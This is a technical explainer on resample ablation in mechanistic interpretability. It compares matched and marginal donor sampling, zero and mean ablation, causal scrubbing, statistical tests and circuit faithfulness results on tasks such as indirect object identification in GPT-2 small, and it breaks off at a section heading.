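# Resample ablation in mechanistic interpretability and the choice between matched and marginal samples

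## What resample ablation does

Resample ablation tests what one part of a neural network contributes to the network's behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on an input and, partway through, replaces the chosen part's output with the output that part produced on a different input. If the network's predictions hardly change, the part probably carried no information about the original input that those predictions needed. If the predictions get worse, the replacement either removed information the network relied on or introduced misleading information, and it is difficult to tell which.

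Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow, use the experiment both to find the parts behind a behaviour and to test explanations they already have. They can draw the other input from a whole collection of texts without regard to the original input (marginal sampling), or only from texts that share some stated property with it (matched sampling). The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same part. Most published measurements come from small language models studied between 2022 and 2024, so they are better evidence about the method than about the largest current systems.

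### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. In each layer, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of neurons) take the current stream as input and add their outputs to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs work on each position separately. After the final layer, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next.

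A component is any part of the model the experimenter chooses to study, such as an attention head, an MLP, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space. Its activation is its output on a given input. Components pass their outputs to later components through the residual stream, so overwriting an activation changes what later components receive but does not affect earlier computation.

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* using GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the right name's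 logit was higher than the wrong name's 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 on average over all the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for GPT-2 small on IOI, presumably because it uses a stricter measure than which of the two names has the higher logit.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. Of these, the name mover heads affect the output most directly. They attend from the last position to the names in the sentence and copy the name they attend to into the output. One of them is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero).

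### One resample ablation, step by step

Suppose someone wants to know how much head 9.9 contributes. The recipient, the input under study, is the sentence about Mary and John. The donor, the input that supplies the replacement activation, might be "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to".

1. Run the model on the donor and store the activation of head 9.9 at the last position.
2. Run the model on the recipient. Everything before the head proceeds as usual.
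3. When the head produces its output, discard it and add the stored vector to the stream instead.
4. Let the later layers compute on the altered stream, and compare the final logits with those of an untouched run on the recipient.

If head 9.9 copies names, the stored vector should favour "Anna", and the lead of "Mary" over "John" should shrink. One pair of sentences is weak evidence, so the experimenter repeats the swap over many recipients and donors and averages the results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to this family of methods, describes the same procedure but calls the donor the "source" and the recipient the "destination". It suggests repeating the procedure for every component of interest.

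Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, have a convenient notation. Write $M(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, $A(x)$ for the activation of component $A$ on $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ for the output when the model runs on $x$ with $A$ set to the value $a$. Putting back the component's own activation changes nothing, so $M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x)$. A resample ablation with donor $x'$ computes $M_A(x, A(x'))$. The loss gap is how much worse the model does with the replacement than without it:

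$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[L(M_A(X, A(X')), M(X))] - \mathbb{E}\,[L(M(X), M(X))]$$

Here $X$ is a random recipient, $X'$ is a donor drawn independently from the same distribution, and $L$ measures how far one output is from another. The second term is zero if $L$ is zero for identical outputs. The reference set is the distribution the donors come from.

Li and Janson compare the altered output with the model's original output, while others compare it with the correct answer. This choice can change the sign of the measured gap. For example, Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the model's preference for the correct name. Replacing the activation of such a head can improve the answers. When it does, the gap is negative if the altered output is compared with the correct answer and positive if it is compared with the original output.

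### Zero and mean ablation

Two simpler alternatives are zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, $M_A(x, 0)$, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average activation over a reference set, $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$. Ablation always requires some replacement because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output.

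Wang and colleagues objected to replacing a head's output with zero because zero is an arbitrary value. If the output hovers around an average far from zero, later components may depend on that average as a fixed offset, and zeroing the head removes the offset along with the information. They also found the results noisy, so they used the mean instead, which keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes whatever varies. The choice of reference set therefore matters. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that one name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them, and solving the task requires that information. So they averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that resampling has the same limitation, since any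 information that all possible donors share with the recipient survives the swap.

Resampling moves an activation further than replacing it with its mean. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the activation, summed over its dimensions. The expected squared distance is $\sigma^2$ when the mean replaces the activation and $2\sigma^2$ when an independent draw does, because both the old value and the new one vary. The typical displacement is therefore about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites this factor to explain a result on an image model, where resampling did more damage than the study's standard ablation at seven of the 12 blocks and less at none. The ranking of the blocks barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

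How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the model and on how much of it the experimenter replaces. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation across seven families of language model. In five of them (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above, because average activations in those models are almost zero. In GPT-2, where the averages are often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Through the Looking Glass* found that zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other when the experimenters replaced only the components they had identified as necessary for a prediction. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with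 resampled values.

### Redwood's case for resampling

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the argument for preferring resampling in 2022, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. They suggest that when people say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that the behaviour doesn't depend on anything in its activations that is specific to the current input. The behaviour may still depend on the activations having their usual range and shape. Inserting enormous numbers would test the stronger claim that nothing uses the activations, but it would wreck almost any model, and nobody who says a component doesn't matter is making that claim. Taking the activation from a random other input tests the weaker claim directly, because the replacement has all the usual properties and no connection to the right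 answer.

Zero and mean ablation test something else, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* sets out three ways in which that can go wrong.

They take the model off-distribution, into states it does not produce on ordinary inputs, and they do so in an unprincipled way. Picture a component whose activations lie on a ring in two dimensions. The mean sits in the empty middle, where the component never puts anything, and zero may lie somewhere else again. A donor's activation is at least always one that the component really produces. (That guarantee covers the component alone, since the rest of the recipient's state comes from a different sentence.)

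They can also raise or lower measured performance even when the ablated module is irrelevant. Redwood's example is a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when a certain module is set to its mean. The module never took that value in training, so training didn't constrain the model's response to it. If the module is irrelevant on the data under study but the model tends to guess too high there, mean ablation pushes its answers higher still and makes the module look important. If the model tends to guess too low, the same ablation makes it more accurate. Random donors avoid both errors because, on average, they preserve the distribution of the module's values.

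Zero and mean ablation also remove variation that the model may rely on. In one example, a model has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. The model normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If an experimenter replaces M2's activation with zero, or with its mean, which for simplicity is also zero, the model responds as it would to dropout. It switches to M3 and performs nearly as before, so the experimenter concludes that M2 was irrelevant. With a resampled activation, M2 does not appear to be switched off, so the model keeps using it, receives the wrong content and does much worse.

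Redwood's researchers call this example somewhat unrealistic, but Wang and colleagues had already found something similar. When they mean-ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They guessed, but did not test, that dropout during training caused this backup behavior.

The dropout case can also be read differently. Li and Janson point out that in a model trained with dropout, zero is a neutral value, which later parts of the model have learned to treat as the absence of a signal. Zero ablation is then a fair test of whether the model could manage without M2, while resampling tests whether the model uses M2's output when it runs normally. An explanation of how the model works needs the second test, so Redwood's argument holds for that purpose. It leaves open whether all the extra damage from resampling reflects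 M2's importance. Li and Janson object that much of it comes from false information in the donor's activation. They propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that harms the model least.

### From shuffled columns to swapped activations

Statisticians resampled the inputs of models long before anyone resampled internal activations. Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* dates the idea to at least 2001, when Leo Breiman scrambled individual variables to see how his random forests used them. To measure how much a model depends on a patient's age, for example, one replaces each patient's age with that of a random other patient and records how much the expected loss rises. Shuffling the age column of the dataset does this, so the method is commonly called permutation importance. The loss gap above is the same quantity with an internal activation in place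 of an input variable.

A separate line of work came from the study of causation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as fixing some variables inside a system to the values they would have had under a different input. Researchers were applying such swaps to language models by 2020, choosing the inputs to make a particular point. Causal scrubbing, which followed in 2022, tests a whole explanation of a behaviour by making random swaps wherever the explanation implies that they should do no harm. The causal scrubbing write-up credits the IOI project as a strong inspiration.

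### Two procedures under one name

This double ancestry may partly explain why "resample ablation" now has two meanings. Chan and colleagues, and Li and Janson, use the term when the donor is random. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for a swap from a deliberately corrupted prompt, written to differ from the recipient in a chosen respect. Miller and colleagues treat the term as interchangeable with activation patching, the general name for overwriting activations with stored ones, and their donors are also corrupted inputs.

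Recent papers still differ on how to choose the replacement activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines resample ablation as inserting the activation from an input's paired counterfactual. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one activation at random from a pool that covers all token positions in 96 IOI prompts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) averages over 16 random draws for each feature it tests.

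Paired and random donors test for different information. If a head in the Mary and John sentence tracks only the place, the store, a paired donor that changes only the names leaves that head's activation nearly unchanged, so the loss gap is close to zero whether or not the model uses the information. A random donor also changes the place, so the gap will reflect any use the model makes of it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired donors for this selectivity. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a donor that names the Louvre identifies the components that process the landmark, while an Italian translation identifies those that register the language.

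However, a paired donor depends on the recipient, so its activation can still carry information about the recipient that helps with the task. Li and Janson therefore count the paired version as only a partial ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they found that the two procedures gave similar but not identical importance rankings of the heads and MLPs, with a rank correlation of 0.828. The term "resample ablation" doesn't specify how the donor was chosen, so readers have to check this before they can interpret a paper's results.

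## Stating the claim and choosing the reference set

Before running a resample ablation, the experimenter has to decide which donor inputs should leave the model's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that an attention head contributes only information about whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. Then the model should predict the next verb in "The keys to the cabinet" equally well when the head's activation is replaced with its activation on "The dogs in the yard", since both subjects are plural. The hypothesis implies nothing about a donor with a singular subject. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats hypotheses in general this way, as rules that permit some swaps of an activation between two inputs and forbid others.

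### The null hypothesis

Write $\phi(x)$ for the value of the predicate on input $x$ (here, singular or plural), $Y$ for the correct answer to $X$, $\ell$ for the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ for the reference set. The null hypothesis is that once donor and recipient agree on the predicate, the model does equally well, on average, whichever donor the activation came from. The recipient's own activation counts as one of the permitted choices, so

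$$H_0:\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(M_A(X, A(X')), Y)] = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(M(X), Y)], \qquad X' \sim \mathcal{D}\ \text{ given }\ \phi(X') = \phi(X)$$

If the predicate takes the same value on every input, any input in the reference set can be the donor, which is marginal sampling. The null hypothesis is then that the model does not need anything in the component's output that varies across the reference set.

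The equality concerns average losses because a null hypothesis of identical outputs would always be false. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) make this point about input features in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*: the output of a dense network depends on every feature, so changing any one of them shifts the output at least slightly. However, the equality can hold on average while failing badly on individual inputs.

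### What the reference set holds constant

The swap preserves whatever is constant across the reference set, so the experiment tests whether the model depends on information beyond what is typical of that set.

Suppose a learned feature means "this is Python", with the value 5 on Python code and 0 on all other text, and the recipient is a Python function. If the reference set covers all kinds of text, of which 5% is Python, then 95% of donors supply a 0. With those donors, later components no longer receive the signal that the text is code, so the predictions get worse and the experimenter rejects the null hypothesis. If the reference set contains only Python, every donor supplies a 5, so the swap changes nothing and the loss gap is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on the feature.

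The law of total variance gives the general form:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid \phi)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}\,[A \mid \phi])$$

When $\phi$ is "is it Python?", the within-group term is zero and the between-group term is $25 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 1.19$. Drawing donors from all text scrambles both kinds of variation. If the donors come only from Python, resampling scrambles just the variation within Python, which is zero for this feature.

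Both results are correct. Resampling from the broad set tests whether the feature helps the model distinguish code from other text, while resampling from the narrow set tests whether it helps distinguish one Python program from another. For a Python recipient, drawing donors from the narrow set is the same as drawing them from the broad set and matching on "is Python". So if unmatched donors do damage and matched donors do none, the model probably uses the feature to tell whether the text is Python and for little else.

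Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, deliberately chose a narrow reference set. They replaced features with their means over a task's examples so that their circuits would contain only features that vary between examples. Their circuit for a coding task could therefore leave out the "is Python" features. If they had used zeros instead, they would have had to include every feature that any part of the task depends on. The resulting circuit is small and readable, but the absence of a Python feature from it isn't evidence that the model ignores the programming language.

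### Ablating the component or everything else

An experimenter can test whether a component is necessary by replacing it and leaving the rest of the model alone, or whether it is sufficient by keeping it and replacing everything else. For a set of components $C$ with complement $\bar{C}$, the necessity test computes $M_C(x, C(x'))$ and the sufficiency test computes $M_{\bar{C}}(x, \bar{C}(x'))$.

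A head can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. If two heads both copy the right name and the model needs only one copy, neither head is necessary, though either might be sufficient. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example, since backup heads can take over from them. If the model instead needs one head to find the name and another to copy it, both are necessary and neither is sufficient.

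Sufficiency also depends on the reference set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes resample ablation as giving an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone. One reason is that the replaced components still supply whatever the donors share with the recipient, such as the sentence template. The whole model always passes a sufficiency test because there is nothing left to replace. Researchers therefore want small circuits and also check completeness, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines as including all the important paths that affect the output.

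A common check on completeness is to run the complement by itself. If the circuit contains what the task requires, the rest of the model should do badly. *Query Circuits* (2025) found low faithfulness scores for complements, but on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Challenge, the scores were around 0.1 to 0.2. Randomly constructed circuits scored about the same on those benchmarks, so the nonzero scores were not evidence that the original circuits were incomplete.

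Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used two scores to search for heads. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts containing 200 copies of the symbols B and C in varying proportions, and measured how the proportion changed the model's preference between two answer words. The first score measures how much of this effect disappears when the heads' outputs are replaced with zeros. The second measures how closely the effect reappears when each output is replaced with its mean from prompts with the opposite proportion. Neither replacement is a random donor, but the logic is the same. The two scores trade off against each other. When all the Cs came first, heads chosen for both scores removed 0.655 of the effect and recovered 0.759, while a baseline method's heads removed 0.704 and recovered 0.648. Li and colleagues add that even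 good recovery does not show that the heads are sufficient, since the rest of the model is still running; testing that would require replacing the rest.

### Why a rejection counts for more than a pass

If a claim is true, the swaps it permits don't change the average loss. A clear rise in loss therefore contradicts the claim, though it doesn't show whether the swap removed something the model needed or added conflicting information from the donor. An unchanged loss is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a false claim can also imply that the loss won't change.

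*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tried causal scrubbing on small artificial computations whose workings the experimenters knew. In a comment on that post, a *Causal scrubbing* co-author regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses. The co-author would rather have presented it as a way to compute one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with the truth.

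Researchers usually report the comparison as a percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after all the permitted swaps. $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct labels, so that each model output is compared with the label of another input. *Causal scrubbing* uses this baseline because the aim is to explain why the model makes its guesses, and someone with no explanation could only propose that inputs and outputs are unrelated.

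Shuffling gives a higher baseline loss than always guessing the average. In one of the *Practical Pitfalls* experiments, the task is to add four random digits, and the loss is squared error. Always answering 18, the average sum, gives an expected loss of 33, the variance of the sums. Shuffling doubles this to 66 in theory, because the guess and the label vary independently, and the experimenters measured 68.2. An ablation that reduced a perfect adder to answering 18 every time would therefore still "recover" half the loss. The percentage of loss recovered can also be negative or exceed 100, and the *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes it as an arithmetic aid with little meaning as a fraction.

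The method worked well on the digit task. The true computation added the digits in a fixed order, and the experimenters tested 24 hypotheses about that order. Hypotheses equivalent to the true computation had a loss of about zero, and the loss rose with the number of additions a hypothesis got wrong.

### False hypotheses that pass

The same post constructs cases where the method fails. In one, the inputs are pairs of bits and the correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ. The model returns the first bit, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, for an average loss of 0.5. The false hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis, any input can be swapped for one with the same second bit, which makes the first bit random. The model then has a 50% chance of being right on each input. It does worse on the two inputs it had right and better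 on the two it had wrong, so the average loss stays at 0.5 (the measured value was 0.51).

The post counts this as 100% of the loss recovered. But shuffled labels also give 0.5, so there was no performance to explain, and the percentage is zero divided by zero.

In another case, the label is the sum of an array whose last element is either 1 or −1. The model computes the sum correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter. Resampling that element leaves it unchanged half the time. A quarter of the time it turns a 1 into a −1, which cancels the model's mistake and makes the error 0. In the remaining quarter it turns a −1 into a 1, which makes the error 4. The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels raises it to 6, so the gap between the model and that baseline is real, and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of it.

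The post calls this cancellation, and warns that it is more likely when the model is bad at the task, because a model with many errors has more room to improve by accident. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix has a more extreme example, in which a false hypothesis makes the model look better than it is. A model must guess the last bit of a hash, which it can't compute. On easy questions a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so it guesses. On hard questions a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The false hypothesis is that the model computes the right answer to hard questions. The experimenter therefore matches donors on that answer, and half of the hard questions receive a donor on which the model happened to guess it. The average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 points a question because the predicate used for matching supplies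 information the model couldn't compute.

A hypothesis can also pass because it is too vague. If someone claims that part of a network sorts a list, the claim passes whether the model uses quicksort or merge sort, because both turn the same input into the same output. A commenter objected that this holds only when the claim treats the sorting as a single step. If the hypothesis breaks quicksort into its intermediate steps and the model uses merge sort, the swaps will hurt the model's performance. Equivalence also depends on the reference set. In the post's example, two formulas for comparing a pair of numbers agreed on every test input, but those inputs all ran from 1 to 9. Another commenter noticed that the formulas agree only when both numbers have the same sign.

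### Average loss or individual outputs

Several readers of *Practical Pitfalls* proposed remedies for cancellation. The simplest is to take the absolute difference in loss on each input before averaging. The average is then 0.5 in the XOR case and 1 in the offset case, so neither hypothesis passes. Another was to look for the worst swaps the hypothesis permits. In the XOR case this doubles the loss to 1, since every input has a permitted donor that gives the wrong answer. One author agreed that this would catch the post's main examples, but expected a maximum to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

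Others wanted to drop the labels and compare the altered model's outputs directly with the original's, for example by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A commenter on the *Causal scrubbing* appendix argued for this with the example of a model that has learned sin(x) and is evaluated on data where the label is always 0. An ablation that changed the model's output to cos(x) would give the same average squared error and recover 100% of the loss, even though the model would now be computing a different function.

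*Causal scrubbing* defends the use of average loss. It argues that the behavior to be explained is often an average, such as a model's good performance on a validation set. Comparing outputs would also require explaining every source of noise, even the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network. The paper adds that matching outputs don't guarantee a complete explanation. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components, a circuit containing only the first reproduces the output perfectly but misses the other two.

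A critic replied that what looks like noise on one dataset may matter on another. A heuristic with no net effect on the test data, or a leftover memorised rule, could determine whether the model generalises.

Much of this disagreement is about which claim is being tested. Average loss is the right measure for the claim that a mechanism explains a model's average score. But researchers who ablate a single component usually want to claim that the model uses only the predicate from it, which implies that the model's behaviour stays the same on each input. Large changes on individual inputs refute that claim even if they cancel out in the average. Reporting both average loss and per-input changes takes almost no extra work, since the same runs supply them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* similarly reports both KL divergence and task accuracy for circuits, because KL divergence covers the whole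 vocabulary and can give too much weight to words that are irrelevant to the task.

### From a loss gap to a p-value

A measured gap is never exactly zero, so the experimenter needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Burns and colleagues obtain it by repeated replacement. They worked with input features, filling in part of an image or text with plausible substitutes, but the recipe carries over to activations:

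1. Record the model's score $t$ with the recipient's own activation, for example the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Draw $K$ permitted donors and record the score $\tilde{t}_k$ with each one's activation.
3. Count how many donors did at least as well as the original, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde{t}_k \ge t\}}{K + 1}$$

The added ones count the original activation as one of the draws. If it is interchangeable with the donor activations, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ scores, and it ranks first with probability $1/(K+1)$. With 99 donors, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To test a claim about a whole dataset, the experimenter can use the average score over all recipients as $t$ and redraw every recipient's donor $K$ times.

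This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis, shuffling the original activation with the donors' activations would not change the distribution of scores. That is a stronger condition than equal average losses. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, give the conditions for input variables. The replacement must have the same distribution as the original given all the other variables, which are held fixed, and it must carry no further information about the answer. Shuffling a column without regard to the others breaks the first condition when the variables are correlated, and they note that it then fails to control false positives.

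Activations are strongly correlated because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. A head's activation from a random donor may therefore not fit the rest of the recipient's state as the original did. This mismatch can produce a small p-value even if the model gets nothing from the head that it couldn't get elsewhere. Matching donors on a predicate helps only to the extent that the predicate captures what the activation shares with the rest of the recipient.

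The experimenter also has to count distinct prompts, not runs, because running one prompt many times provides no evidence about other prompts. Li and colleagues used four symbol orderings, three of which allow only one prompt for each proportion. When they compared their method with the baseline at eight heads, they therefore gave a confidence interval only for the randomly ordered prompts.

### Testing many components at once

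GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If none of them mattered and someone tested each at the 0.05 level, about seven would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.00035, which makes even one false positive unlikely. This takes a lot of compute, because a p-value that small requires at least 2,879 donors per head. *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* advises against settling for a p-value of 0.02 even for a single claim.

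Burns and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components reported as important. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this when the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. For models too slow to run thousands of times, they offer a test with one draw per feature. If a feature doesn't matter, the original is as likely to score higher than its replacement as lower, so the number of originals that score much lower can be used to estimate how many score much higher by chance. If 40 features score higher by more than some margin and three score lower by more than the same margin, the estimated false discovery rate is $(1+3)/40$, or 10%. The formal guarantee requires independent features, which heads are not, although the test kept the false discovery rate within its target in their simulations.

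Using the same data to pick the most important components and measure their importance exaggerates their importance, because the selection favours components that scored high by chance. Li and colleagues chose and evaluated their heads on separate batches, then tested the heads on a different task. Removing eight heads chosen on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

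### Testing whole circuits

Circuit studies long reported faithfulness scores without a reference point. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) observed that this makes the IOI circuit's published score of 0.2 hard to interpret, and they built significance tests for circuits. They applied the tests to six circuits. A compiler called Tracr had hard-coded two of them into transformers, so the correct circuits were known. The other four were the IOI circuit, a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a date range with a later year ("greater-than"), and two circuits from toy models, one that repeats earlier sequences ("induction") and one that completes Python docstrings.

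Three of the tests are strict. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on half of the inputs, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. For independence, the scores of the complement should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model. For minimality, no edge (a connection between two components) should be superfluous. Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of removing a superfluous edge by adding random paths to the circuit and removing an edge from each. An edge of the circuit fails if removing it does not have a significantly larger effect than this, after a Bonferroni correction.

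| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |

The circuits that failed on equivalence did so by a wide margin. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three discovered circuits did so on 10% or fewer. On minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

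The passes need more caution because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit passed independence with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset has only 40 sequences. It is also the only discovered circuit they tested by replacing activations with zeros instead of activations from altered prompts, so its better record does not show how it would perform under resampling.

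They also ran two less strict tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. At their settings, a circuit passes if it beats at least 96. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the two toy-model circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. In the necessity test, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from outside it. When the random sets could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed.

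In tests of necessity on IOI and greater-than, replacing the whole model's activations surprisingly did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This happened when the replacements came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. A likely reason is that replacing everything amounts to running the model on the altered prompt, which is a coherent input, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

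Later work has made random baselines more common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. Because every circuit passes, this baseline can't separate good circuits from mediocre ones. Shi and colleagues had already described equal-sized random circuits as the easier version of their test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomised weights and comparing the results. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found regions of a dead salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar artefact in a language model with random weights, where an analysis of 300 film-review sentences found components that correlated with sentiment. Correcting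 for multiple tests removes that artefact, but other effects are large compared with chance and still no larger than those in a random network. The paper describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing practice to this comparison, but their random circuits come from the trained model, so the tests can't show whether training produced the effect.

A significance test also can't distinguish between explanations that all pass it. *Dead Salmons* argues that large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce a behaviour on its own, so incompatible circuits can fit the same experiments equally well. More draws only make each of these circuits more certain to pass. The paper proposes more targeted interventions, for which the candidate explanations predict different results.

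## Drawing donors from the whole reference set

For a component $A$, marginal sampling works as follows:

1. Draw a recipient $x$ from the reference set.
2. Draw a donor $x'$ from the same set, independently of $x$.
3. Replace $A(x)$ with $A(x')$ and record how much the loss rises.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ donors, then repeat everything for $n$ recipients, and average the rises.

### Total ablation

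Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the recipient. The replacement then gives no information about which member of the reference set the recipient is. Constants such as zeros and means meet this definition, and so does the activation of an independently drawn donor. Adding random noise to $A(x)$ is only a partial ablation, because the result still depends on $A(x)$.

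This independence is easy to break by accident. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 IOI prompts of varying length. Few prompts reach the last positions, and if one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its final position is its own activation, so replacing the activation with that mean would remove nothing. They therefore used one pooled mean for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

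The same leak occurs when an input serves as its own donor, since the swap then changes nothing. If the reference set is a sample of $N$ inputs and the experimenter draws donors with replacement, this happens once in $N$ draws on average and shrinks the measured gap by an average fraction of $1/N$. That is 4% with 25 inputs and less than 0.1% with 1,209. Excluding the recipient from the draw removes the bias if the sample contains no duplicates.

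### Positions and prompt lengths

A component has an activation at every token position, so the experimenter must choose which positions to replace. Li and Janson replaced the activations at every position except the start token's, a fixed token placed before every prompt. This exception makes no difference under resampling, because nothing precedes the start token, so its activations are the same on every input. It matters for zero ablation, since heads may attend to the start token when nothing in the text is relevant to them.

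In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and measured the effects at the final position only. Their prompts asked for a fact, such as which sport a player plays. Replacing the final position tests what the component contributes directly at the point of prediction, but it would miss a head that acts earlier in the sentence, for example by detecting at the second "John" that the name has already occurred.

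The positions where activations are replaced should match the claim being tested. The docstring circuit specifies a position for each of its connections, but its discoverers replaced activations without distinguishing positions. In their test, the circuit answered 58% of prompts correctly, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues restricted the circuit to its stated positions, its score fell sharply. The original test had also let the circuit use its connections at other positions.

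When prompts differ in length, a position in the recipient may also have no counterpart in the donor. Li and Janson cut a longer donor down to the recipient's length and added padding tokens to the left of a shorter one. They chose this after trying other schemes, such as taking the last tokens of a longer donor or padding on the right. Cutting off the end doesn't change the remaining activations in a model like GPT-2, where activations never depend on later tokens. However, it can pair the recipient's last position, where the model predicts a name, with the middle of the donor's sentence.

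Misalignment of this kind probably inflates the loss gap. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on the greater-than task, where all prompts share a template, so "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" lines up word for word with "The deal began in 1547 and ended in 15". It did relatively more damage on IOI, which mixes several templates. They attribute this to activations carrying information about the tokens at and around their position, which conflicts with the recipient's tokens. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

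An experimenter who replaces only the final position can avoid the problem by always using the donor's final position, whatever the donor's length. *Conditional Co-Ablation* draws from a pool of activations from all positions, which also removes the need for alignment, but many of the draws then come from positions where the component may have a different function. Li and Janson argue that work on natural text will need methods that ignore position. They consider it an advantage of optimal ablation that it can use a single constant for every position.

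### A cheap way to draw donors

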